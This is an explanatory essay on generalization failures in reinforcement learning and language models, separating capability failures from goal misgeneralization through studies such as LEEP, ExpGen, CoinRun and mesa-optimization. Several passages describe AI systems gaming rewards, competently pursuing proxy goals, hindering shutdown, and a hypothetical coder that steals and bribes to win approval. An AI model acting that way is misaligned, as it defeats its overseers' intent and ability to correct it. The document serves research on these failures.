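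Choosing the action that is best in most of the possible environments can also fail. For example, an action that earns a reward of 1 in 99 of 100 equally likely environments and −1,000 in the last has an average reward of about −9, even though it is the best action in nearly all of them. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that is optimal for any single environment consistent with the training data can do arbitrarily worse at test time than the best policy for the epistemic POMDP.

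### Why general-purpose randomness can fail

Randomizing cut the loss from 8 to about 1 in the example with the shirt and the coat. A designer could make every policy more random, for instance with the bonus for varied choices that helped agents in CoinRun, but such a bonus does not depend on how much the agent knows about a particular situation.

Suppose the agent can label 90 percent of the pictures with certainty, and the other 10 percent are like the shirt and the coat. An agent that always gives its most likely answer loses 0.8 per picture on average. If it must use the same level of randomness for every picture, it does best by giving its most likely answer with probability 0.83, and loses about 0.39. If it can randomize only on the uncertain pictures, it loses about 0.1.

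Randomness is more harmful where a wrong action causes lasting damage, such as near a cliff. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with general-purpose randomness can also do arbitrarily worse than the best policy at test time. They found one exception, a class of goal-reaching problems in which training with a bonus for varied choices is equivalent to solving an epistemic POMDP with a particular kind of uncertainty about the reward. In a maze, by contrast, the best agent might walk straight to the goal when the maze resembles its training mazes and wander otherwise.

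### How LEEP works

Nobody can compute P(M | D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a group of policies. The algorithm is called LEEP, for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP:

1. Draw several sets of levels at random from the training levels, with replacement, so that the sets overlap. Each set represents one guess at what the true environment is like.
2. Start a separate policy for each set.
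3. Let each policy play levels from its own set.
4. Update each policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then use the combined policy at test time.

The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

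Suppose three of four policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Each direction's highest probability among the four is 0.9, so the combined policy picks each half of the time. An average of the four would go left 70 percent of the time. When all four go left with probability 0.9, the combined policy does the same. The agent therefore acts at random mainly where the policies disagree, which is roughly where the training levels don't determine the right action.

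The penalty in step 4 has a theoretical basis. For memoryless policies, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy's return in the approximate POMDP is at least the members' average return on their own sets of levels, minus a term that grows as the members diverge from the combined policy. The guarantee is therefore useless if the members master their own levels in incompatible ways.

### Results on Procgen

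Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP, using four policies and 200 training levels, on four Procgen games known for large generalization gaps. They compared it with PPO, which already included the bonus for varied choices. LEEP earned clearly higher returns than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, its returns matched PPO's and varied less between runs. LEEP had a smaller generalization gap than PPO in all four games.

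When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of Maze, its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided the decline. The result fits the account well, because a random walker in a small maze sometimes reaches the goal by chance, while an agent that is confident about a wrong turn may never leave the corner it leads to. The account also fits Keshari's finding in Miner, where always taking the most probable action scored far below sampling actions from the policy.

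Other experiments on Maze tested which parts of LEEP matter. A group of policies without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, and so did a version that averaged the policies' probabilities. Distral, a similarly structured method built for learning several tasks at once, sped up training but did not improve play on new levels.

Combining policies can provide part of the benefit, even without explicitly accounting for uncertainty. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy an already trained agent. They found that a group of these copies, trained on varied data from the training environments, can generalize significantly better than the original agent.

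LEEP did much worse when Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested it on all 16 Procgen games in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They ran the original code for 25 million steps, and used Ghosh and colleagues' own scores where they couldn't reproduce them. LEEP beat PPO on new levels of BigFish, Heist and Maze and scored lower on the other 13 games. In Miner, it averaged 1.1 on new levels, compared with 7.8 for PPO. It averaged only 1.9 on the training levels, so it had hardly learned the game. In Dodgeball, where the original study reported a gain, LEEP scored 1.9 and PPO scored 2.2.

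Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies give a crude approximation of the epistemic POMDP and that better approximations may be hard to scale up. The method also has no memory, so unlike the best agent in the image game, it can't rule out an action that has just failed. Policies trained on overlapping levels can make the same mistake. If the same background detail appeared alongside reward in every training level, all four policies may rely on it and agree on a wrong action.

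### Learning to explore

In LEEP, disagreement leads to random actions, which are a slow way to search a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues replaced them with a policy trained to explore. At each training step, this policy gets a larger reward the more the current screen differs from those it has already seen in the episode, and it gets no reward from the game itself. In Maze, it learned to visit every reachable place except the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

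The exploring policy generalized to new levels far better than the reward-seeking policies. After training on 200 levels of Maze, its generalization gap was 1.7 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for reward-seeking agents. The researchers suggest that a reward-seeking agent can memorize the particular path to the reward in each maze, whereas a good way of exploring, such as following a wall, is much the same in every maze.

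Their algorithm, ExpGen, also trains ten reward-seeking policies. At test time, the agent follows them when enough of them choose the same action, and otherwise hands control to the exploring policy for a few steps. The number of steps is random, because the agent might otherwise shuttle between two places, with one policy undoing what the other has done. The average returns on new levels were:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
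|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

ExpGen scored higher than LEEP on 15 of the 16 games. Its large gains over PPO were in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to navigate. Other methods did better in BigFish and Dodgeball, especially ones that train the agent to ignore irrelevant visual changes.

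A later result suggests that recognition is the main difficulty in Dodgeball and BigFish. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) changes the network so that it attends to only some parts of the screen. On new levels, its average return was 10.95 in Dodgeball and 21.61 in BigFish, compared with 2.19 and 2.35 for a plain convolutional network. In Maze the gain was much smaller, from 4.69 to 5.41, which is well below ExpGen's score, though the two studies may not be directly comparable. Uncertainty about which way to go and trouble recognizing the screen seem to need different remedies.

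Exploring at test time is safe in a game where a wrong turn wastes a few steps, but in other settings one wrong action can be disastrous. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues suggest adding a group of estimators that predict how harmful each action would be, so that the agent avoids the dangerous ones. Exploration also takes time that an informed agent would not need. Training ten networks takes a lot of computation, and there are ways to detect uncertainty with less. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) runs a single network several times with dropout on to detect when the policy is unsure of its next action.

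### What memory adds

In theory, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP usually needs memory, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. But memory also gives an agent another way to memorize its training levels. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which the walls and the goal were invisible. It solved 85 percent of the training mazes, apparently by bumping into walls until it could tell which maze it was in. On new mazes, it did about as well as random play. Adding memory to their ordinary reward-seeking agents also made generalization worse.

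Whether memory helps therefore depends on which uses of it the training rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) keeps the agent in the same environment for a random number of training episodes before the environment changes. Remembering where the goal was in an early episode then helps in later ones, so an agent that seeks only reward has a reason to explore first.

Human demonstrations can also supply exploratory behavior. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, asked people to play Maze and Heist while seeing only their immediate surroundings. These players couldn't plan a route and had to search, so they averaged 51.6 steps in Maze, compared with 28.6 for people who saw the whole level. The researchers then trained a policy with memory to copy the blindfolded players, but let it see the whole level. It scored about the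 same on training levels as a policy that copied fully informed players and clearly higher on new ones. The policy that copied informed players still overfit even with 4,600 of their games, which contained about as many steps in total as the blindfolded players' 2,000 games.

They repeated the experiment with a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes, training on two shapes and testing on two others. The robot's success rates, in percent, depended on what the people who guided the arm could see:

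| What the demonstrators saw | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full image | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Moderate noise over the image | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Heavy noise over the image | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| The image with the hole masked | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

Heavy noise hurt the results because the demonstrators themselves succeeded only 58 percent of the time. The researchers also prove a bound on the loss on new tasks. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator knew about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated, so halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. However, somebody has to choose a suitable blindfold for each kind of task, and one that hides too much leaves the demonstrator acting nearly at random.

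### Language models that repeat a wrong answer

Language models are a recent, larger-scale test of the account, because reinforcement learning often rewards them for one correct answer to each question, as DQN learned one label for each picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on mathematics problems in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, they told it only to try again. On about 70 percent of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

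Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives. Liu and colleagues show that when a model's answers have entropy H, a measure of how varied they are, two independent attempts agree with a probability of at least e^(−H), or 61 percent at an entropy of 0.5. Several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning also gave fewer distinct answers than before training. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of distinct answers fell from 38.0 to 15.4 percent.

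Unlike the DQN agent, these models could see their earlier attempts and still repeated themselves, so access to memory wasn't enough. Liu and colleagues changed the training to allow several attempts per problem. They told the model to "try again" after each mistake, gave smaller rewards for later successes and penalized repeated answers. Accuracy over several attempts rose by up to 14 percent, while accuracy on the first attempt stayed about the same.

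*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of several possible environments. Its training method, BARL, treats each candidate answer to a question as a hypothesis about the environment, and lowers the weight of a hypothesis when the rewards along the way don't match it. In a small test, the model saw one of three symbols and had to produce it three times in a row, but training used only two of the symbols. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorized the two training solutions and failed on the third symbol. A model trained with BARL learned to try new sequences when earlier ones had failed, and it generalized better, especially when the researchers told it that the answer was a repeated symbol, a hint that acts as a better prior.

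The gains on real mathematics problems were much smaller. Averaged over four tests, BARL scored 60.3 percent with the smallest model, compared with 58.4 percent for a standard method and 59.6 percent for a stronger one. With two larger models, it beat the stronger method by about half a point. It also used up to 50 percent fewer tokens than the standard method. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues limited a model to very short responses, and it learned to skip its reasoning and state only the answer. Its training accuracy matched that of a model allowed enough length to reason, but it did poorly on new problems.

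*Learning to Explore* (2026) trains language-model agents that operate software to explore only when they need to. It attributes the agents' success with unfamiliar applications mainly to exploration and memory at test time, which also slow them down.

A record of past failures can even encourage repetition. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small language models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, after a software command or piece of code had failed. The system added the failed attempt and the error message to the text that the model reads before its next step. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. About 83 percent of the effect came from the presence of the failed text, regardless of the error message, because the models tend to copy text in their input. Gumaan made the failing actions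 by altering correct ones, so they weren't the models' own mistakes. Larger models may also behave differently.

Telling the models not to repeat the action didn't help. Replacing the failed text with a short description of the error removed 76 percent of the effect. Deleting the attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because the model then read the same text as before its mistake and chose the same action again, as the DQN agent did when its picture didn't change.

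## How capability failures were separated from goal failures

A language model that repeats a failed command and a game agent that pushes against a wall have both lost their competence, unlike an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. Early writing on AI safety grouped both kinds of failure together, and researchers took several years to separate them.

### Distributional shift as one problem

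*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) grouped accidents by where the design of a system goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but be unable to check it often enough. Even with the right objective, a system can make bad decisions because it had too little training data or the data were unrepresentative. The paper puts distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs very different from those in training, in this third group.

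Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concern a cleaning robot. The robot learns on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, then uses them in an office. Having never seen a pet, it tries to wash one with soap. In another example, an agent running a power grid wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region and overloads the grid. Because such systems can be confident when they are wrong, people may not notice the errors in time to step in.

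Under the later distinction, a robot that washes a pet has a goal failure, because it can still wash but washes the wrong thing, while a robot that bumps into desks at random has a capability failure, because it has lost its skill. Amodei and colleagues did not make this distinction, since both failures come from not training in the right situations.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for problems of this kind. In one, the lava world, an agent must reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. After 1 million training steps, two standard algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points on the test. Some agents ran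 straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

Leike and colleagues called this a robustness problem, in which the reward matches what the designer wants but is hard to earn. In a specification problem, the reward itself is wrong. They argued that specification problems deserve higher priority because an agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, and so has an incentive to fix robustness problems itself. That argument assumes that the agent pursues the reward. An agent that has learned to pursue something else has no such incentive, because it can do well by its own standard while its reward falls.

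*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeated these tests with language models. In the lava world, the models had strongly negative scores before training on the task. With reinforcement learning, validation scores rose along with training scores, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also succeeded. On another grid, where a robot must reach a goal on an island without touching the water, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Touching it ends the episode, and a short episode loses fewer points than a long, aimless one. In one training run, a model with 14 billion parameters reached the goal instead, but other runs did not.

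### Benign and malign failures

In early 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided failures by how much competence the system keeps. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that happens to serve an attacker. In a malign failure, it still acts competently, but toward a goal nobody intended. He thought researchers could not rule out benign failures in the worst case and didn't need to, but might be able to rule out malign ones.

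He based his optimism on the argument that training makes a system competent only at what it practices, so a part of the network that never runs in training can't suddenly act intelligently. Whatever produces a malign failure must therefore also be active during training, where researchers can look for it. He admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure is not always sharp. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences slightly wrongly and then search all possible strategies for the one that best fits its prediction. Because of the search, a small error would lead the system to competently pursue the wrong outcome.

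Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how a trained system could come to have a goal of its own in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a network that scores well on the reward, which they call the base objective. That network might itself run a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses to compare plans its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training, rather than one a programmer wrote, so it can differ from the base objective outside training.

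In one example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that seeks anything red earns the same reward. The test mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent reliably goes to the red objects, its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not. If it wanders or gets stuck, its capabilities have failed to generalize too.

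Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, the objective a system appears to pursue, judging from its behavior. They point out that anything has one in a trivial sense. A bottle cap can be said to pursue the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this is not useful to know. To distinguish capability failures from objective failures, researchers therefore need to decide when a goal is a useful explanation of behavior.

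### Two dimensions of robustness

In a short 2019 note, *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's coauthors, proposed splitting robustness into two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the amount of performance a system keeps in new situations. Mikulik separated the two because a system that breaks and one that competently achieves the wrong objective can get the same low score.

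More robustness is always better when it is measured on a single axis, but not when capabilities and objectives have separate axes, because robust capabilities are good only if the system's objective is also right. Mikulik wrote that, for some systems, we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He gave the example of a system that stays capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down.

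Researchers can measure the single axis as a difference in performance, which Mikulik conceded is a clear advantage. He knew of no obvious way to measure the other two. One reader of the note proposed inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation, then counting the steps needed to train a fresh system to do equally well on that reward. More steps would mean the original system had kept more competence. Another reader pointed out that experiments with fine-tuning or prompting often reveal whether a failure comes from a lack of capability. The formal definitions that followed use similar ideas.

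In a 2020 post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger called the two dimensions capability robustness and objective robustness. The terms also apply to agents that run no internal search, so they cover more than the earlier paper's mesa-optimizers. One respondent doubted that the division was useful, because they expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

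*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, 2021) presented the first explicit demonstrations of goal failure in trained agents, which kept their skills but pursued the wrong objective. The 2022 version, by Langosco and colleagues, adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from another group, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, where the designer specifies the wrong reward. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly in a new situation on the same reward it was trained on. This happened in CoinRun when the researchers moved the coin and the agent ran past it.

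*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares goal misgeneralization with shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a convenient but unreliable feature. In goal misgeneralization, the shortcut is in the reward function the agent appears to follow, not just in its policy. The Pong agents that placed their paddle by watching the opponent's had learned a shortcut policy, whereas an agent that seeks red objects instead of doors has a shortcut reward function, which it may follow very flexibly.

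### Agents and devices

To define the failure formally, Langosco and colleagues needed a test of whether an agent is pursuing any goal. They took the test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain things by physics or by goals, whichever works better, as when they explain a falling stone by physics and a chess player by goals. The paper compares the probabilities of two explanations of a system. It can be a device, which is a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next, or an agent, which is described by the goal it pursues.

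The distinction between capability failures and goal failures depends on which description fits the system's behavior, not on its internal workings. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level without any search, by reacting to the board. Fully describing its rule would take a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, would call a network an optimizer only if it searched internally.

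Suppose an observer watches a path of ten moves on a grid and wants to know how well a particular goal explains it. At each step, one of the four possible moves is best for that goal. The observer assumes that the agent picks the best move with probability 1 − ε and one of the other three with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. If k of the ten moves were best, the path has probability

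$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{k}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)^{10-k} d\varepsilon$$

For k = 10, this is 1/11. For k = 5, it is about 1 in 670,000, not much better than the 1 in 1,050,000 for choosing every move at random. The observer then averages over all the goals under consideration, does a similar calculation for devices, and compares the results.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with four balloons as possible goals. They recorded each explanation's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the explanation fits better:

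| Path | As a device | As an agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The path with the long detour still counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. The circles get a low probability because a simple rule explains them very well, and the random path gets one because no rule or goal explains it. Treating every random move as a one-in-four chance would give 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either a rule or a goal gives.

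### The definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in an episode. They define an agent mixture over possible reward functions R and a device mixture over possible devices d:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

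The weights η are prior probabilities, which express how plausible each goal or device is before anyone has seen the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment, meaning that a goal explains its behavior better than a goalless rule does. If the reward is low and the device mixture fits better, it is a capability failure.

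The evaluator must also decide how likely an agent with a given goal is to produce a given trajectory. A common choice makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so high-reward trajectories are much more likely. The evaluator could instead train an agent on each candidate reward and observe how often the trajectory comes up, but that would take far too much computation. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to specify, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems made of several agents do not fit the scheme well.

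### The grid test

They tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, where any accessible cell could be the goal. The four types of path were:

- **In-distribution:** the goal is in its usual cell, and the path takes the shortest route there from a random start.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the goal is in a random cell, but the path still takes the shortest route to the usual one.
- **Capability failure:** the start is random, and the path moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the shortest route between the usual start and the usual goal, it follows that route to the goal.
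- **Robust:** the goal is in a random cell, and the path takes the shortest route there.

The results were:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the capability failure from the other three, but the definition also needs the test reward to distinguish the robust path from the misgeneralizing one, since both head for a goal.

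The probabilities follow from the middle columns. With equal prior odds for agents and devices, and with L_agt and L_dev as the two negative log-likelihoods,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_{\text{agt}} - L_{\text{dev}}}}$$

For the in-distribution path, the difference is 5.7 − 20.8 = −15.1, so the agent explanation is about 3.6 million times more likely. For the capability failure, the difference is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, rather than 0.0674. Rounding can account for the mismatch, since the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 2 to 4, and 0.0674 corresponds to 2.63.

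The device mixture's value of 69 is close to 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, the value for 50 moves chosen at random from four equally likely options. As with the 100 random moves in the earlier experiment, neither explanation does better than chance, and the device mixture scores slightly better than the other.

Langosco and colleagues used rules, not trained networks, to generate these paths, and the rule for capability failure was to move at random. The test therefore shows that the formula can detect random movement, but real agents that lose their competence often freeze or repeat one action instead.

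The same method applies to such an agent. Suppose it pushes against the top wall for 18 steps, like the agent on the five-by-five grid. A quarter of all device rules respond to a wall by going up. Averaged over error rates, such a rule produces 18 pushes in a row with probability 1/19, so the device mixture gives the pushes a probability of about 1/76. Under the agent mixture, the same pushes fit the goal of being in that cell, since pushing against the wall keeps the agent there. That is one of 400 possible goals, so the agent mixture gives the pushes a probability of about 1/7,600. The method therefore gives a probability of about 1 percent that the stuck agent is pursuing a goal. If the evaluator had considered only four goals, including that cell, the two explanations would have been equally probable.

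### A definition based on what the model could do

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, proposed a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It rests on two ideas:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean a new prompt or a little further training.
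- A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs that task well there without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent not with that goal but with some other one. The model does not need to represent a goal internally.

In one experiment, researchers trained an agent that earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past obstacles and lost points at one sphere after another. It could observe its negative rewards but kept following the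 bot.

A simpler example is an assistant that books flights. It learns from past choices how much weight its user, Alice, gives to a trip's cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2. In one of the lists that Alice chose from, and in a new list made up for illustration, the trips score as follows:

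| Trip | Cost | Stops | Night travel | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past list, first trip | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past list, second trip | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past list, third trip | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New list, first trip | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New list, second trip | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the same trip first in the past list, so training doesn't reveal a problem. In the new list, the assistant books the expensive night flight. Shah and colleagues count this kind of error as goal misgeneralization, because changing the assistant's three weights could make it choose well.

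Suppose that Alice had always wanted the fewest daytime flights, and that in her past choices this happened to agree with the assistant's weights. The assistant has no feature that counts daytime flights, so when the two criteria favor different trips, it keeps booking trips that fit its weights. If we treat a series of bookings as a trajectory and Alice's satisfaction as the reward, this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the reward is low and a goal explains the choices well. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because no change to the weights would make the assistant choose the right trips.

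The additional condition helps someone who wants to know whether correcting the goal would be enough. It is less useful for predicting how the system will behave before that correction, since the assistant books the wrong trips just as steadily with or without the missing feature.

The condition also depends on what counts as quick tuning, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent relearned the altered game no faster than a new agent would have learned it, so by that measure it lacked the capability. But it played well as soon as it received translated pictures, so by another measure it still had the capability.

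*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof about agents that competently pursue an unintended goal. It supposes that the intended and unintended goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but that in some other situation, every best policy for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. An agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere then does perfectly in training and fails in the other situation. Training on the reward alone can't rule out such an agent, though the proof does not show how likely training is to produce one.

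### Which failure is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, because an agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that has lost its competence can only cause accidents. The spheres experiment supports this argument. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the misleading bot scored far below zero.

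For more capable systems, Shah and colleagues rely on imagined cases. In one, a system learns to write good software because programmers accept it, but its actual goal is to get them to click the accept button. Once it is capable enough, it steals money and bribes people to click. They consider this particular story implausible but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

An incompetent system can also do serious harm, as in the example of the overloaded power grid. Christiano thought that benign failures could threaten human survival if the stakes were high enough, just as human incompetence could. Amodei and colleagues add that the possible harm depends on what a system controls. A speech recognizer can do relatively little damage, but a program that runs an industrial process can cause harm that people have no chance to correct.

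Much of the disagreement depends on whether causing the harm takes skill. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, with four possible moves at each step. A random mover has about a one in a million chance of making them on each attempt, while a competent agent whose goal lies at the end of that sequence makes them every time. Beside a lake of lava, however, one wrong step is enough. A random mover that stays beside the lava for ten steps has about a 94 percent chance of falling in, while a competent agent with the wrong goal walks past safely because falling in would keep it from its goal. The sphere game is closer to the first case, since random movement there does almost no harm.

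A commenter on Mikulik's note expected capability failures to disappear with scale and alignment failures to get worse. The conditions Langosco and colleagues give for goal misgeneralization fit this prediction. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills instead of memorizing action sequences, and it must contain a proxy that correlates with the reward. More varied training can therefore turn a capability failure into a goal failure if the proxy still correlates with the reward.

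*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) presents evidence against the idea that better systems fail more coherently. It divides a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is the tendency to make different ones. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its squared error of 9 is all bias. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average squared error is also 9, but all variance. The paper compares failures that are mostly bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger.

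Variance can make up a growing share of larger models' error without those models having more accidents, because their total error may be falling. The distinction between bias and variance also differs from the one between goal and capability failures. An agent that pushes against the same wall in every episode has a capability failure, but its mistake is consistent and so counts as bias.

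## Telling the two failures apart and choosing a remedy

An agent that freezes against a wall and an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level can earn the same return, so a designer can't tell from a low test score alone what to fix. The usual response, training on more varied levels, can restore a lost skill but leave a wrong goal in place. To choose a remedy, the designer needs experiments that change one thing about the environment and record the agent's path as well as its return.

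### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

To find out how consistent this was, the researchers trained more agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end but missed the coin. Placing coins randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and larger shares reduced it further.

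An agent heading for the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so collecting coins doesn't prove that it is pursuing them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Suppose such an agent misses 60 coins in 100 levels. An agent that also misses 60 visible coins is ignoring them, and one that misses 50 has a slight tendency to go for them. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline, so they weren't completely ignoring it.

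The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents on the training levels but counted missed coins on the levels with moved coins, so the two rates aren't shares of the same total. If moving the coin also made agents die more often, perhaps because the end of the level now looked unfamiliar, the published rate of capability failures would not include those extra deaths. Counting all the outcomes on the levels with moved coins would show whether this happened, without any new training.

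### Working out what the agent wants instead

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be trying to go right or heading for the wall that always stood next to the coin. In ordinary levels both goals produce the same path. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two goals by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Any tendency to stop at the wall must be weak, because 114 out of 114 would be unlikely if the agent stopped even 3 percent of the time.

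The critic had learned a different proxy from the actor, even though the actor learns from the critic's estimates. The researchers averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the runs with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell once it had gone through. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that it would stop to the left of the wall, so only the agent's behavior showed where it would go.

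Two features of the rewarded object can also appear together in training but separately at test time. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This counts as a wrong goal only if the designer wanted lines, since training had rewarded yellow and diagonal equally. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner, so both kinds of failure occurred in one experiment.

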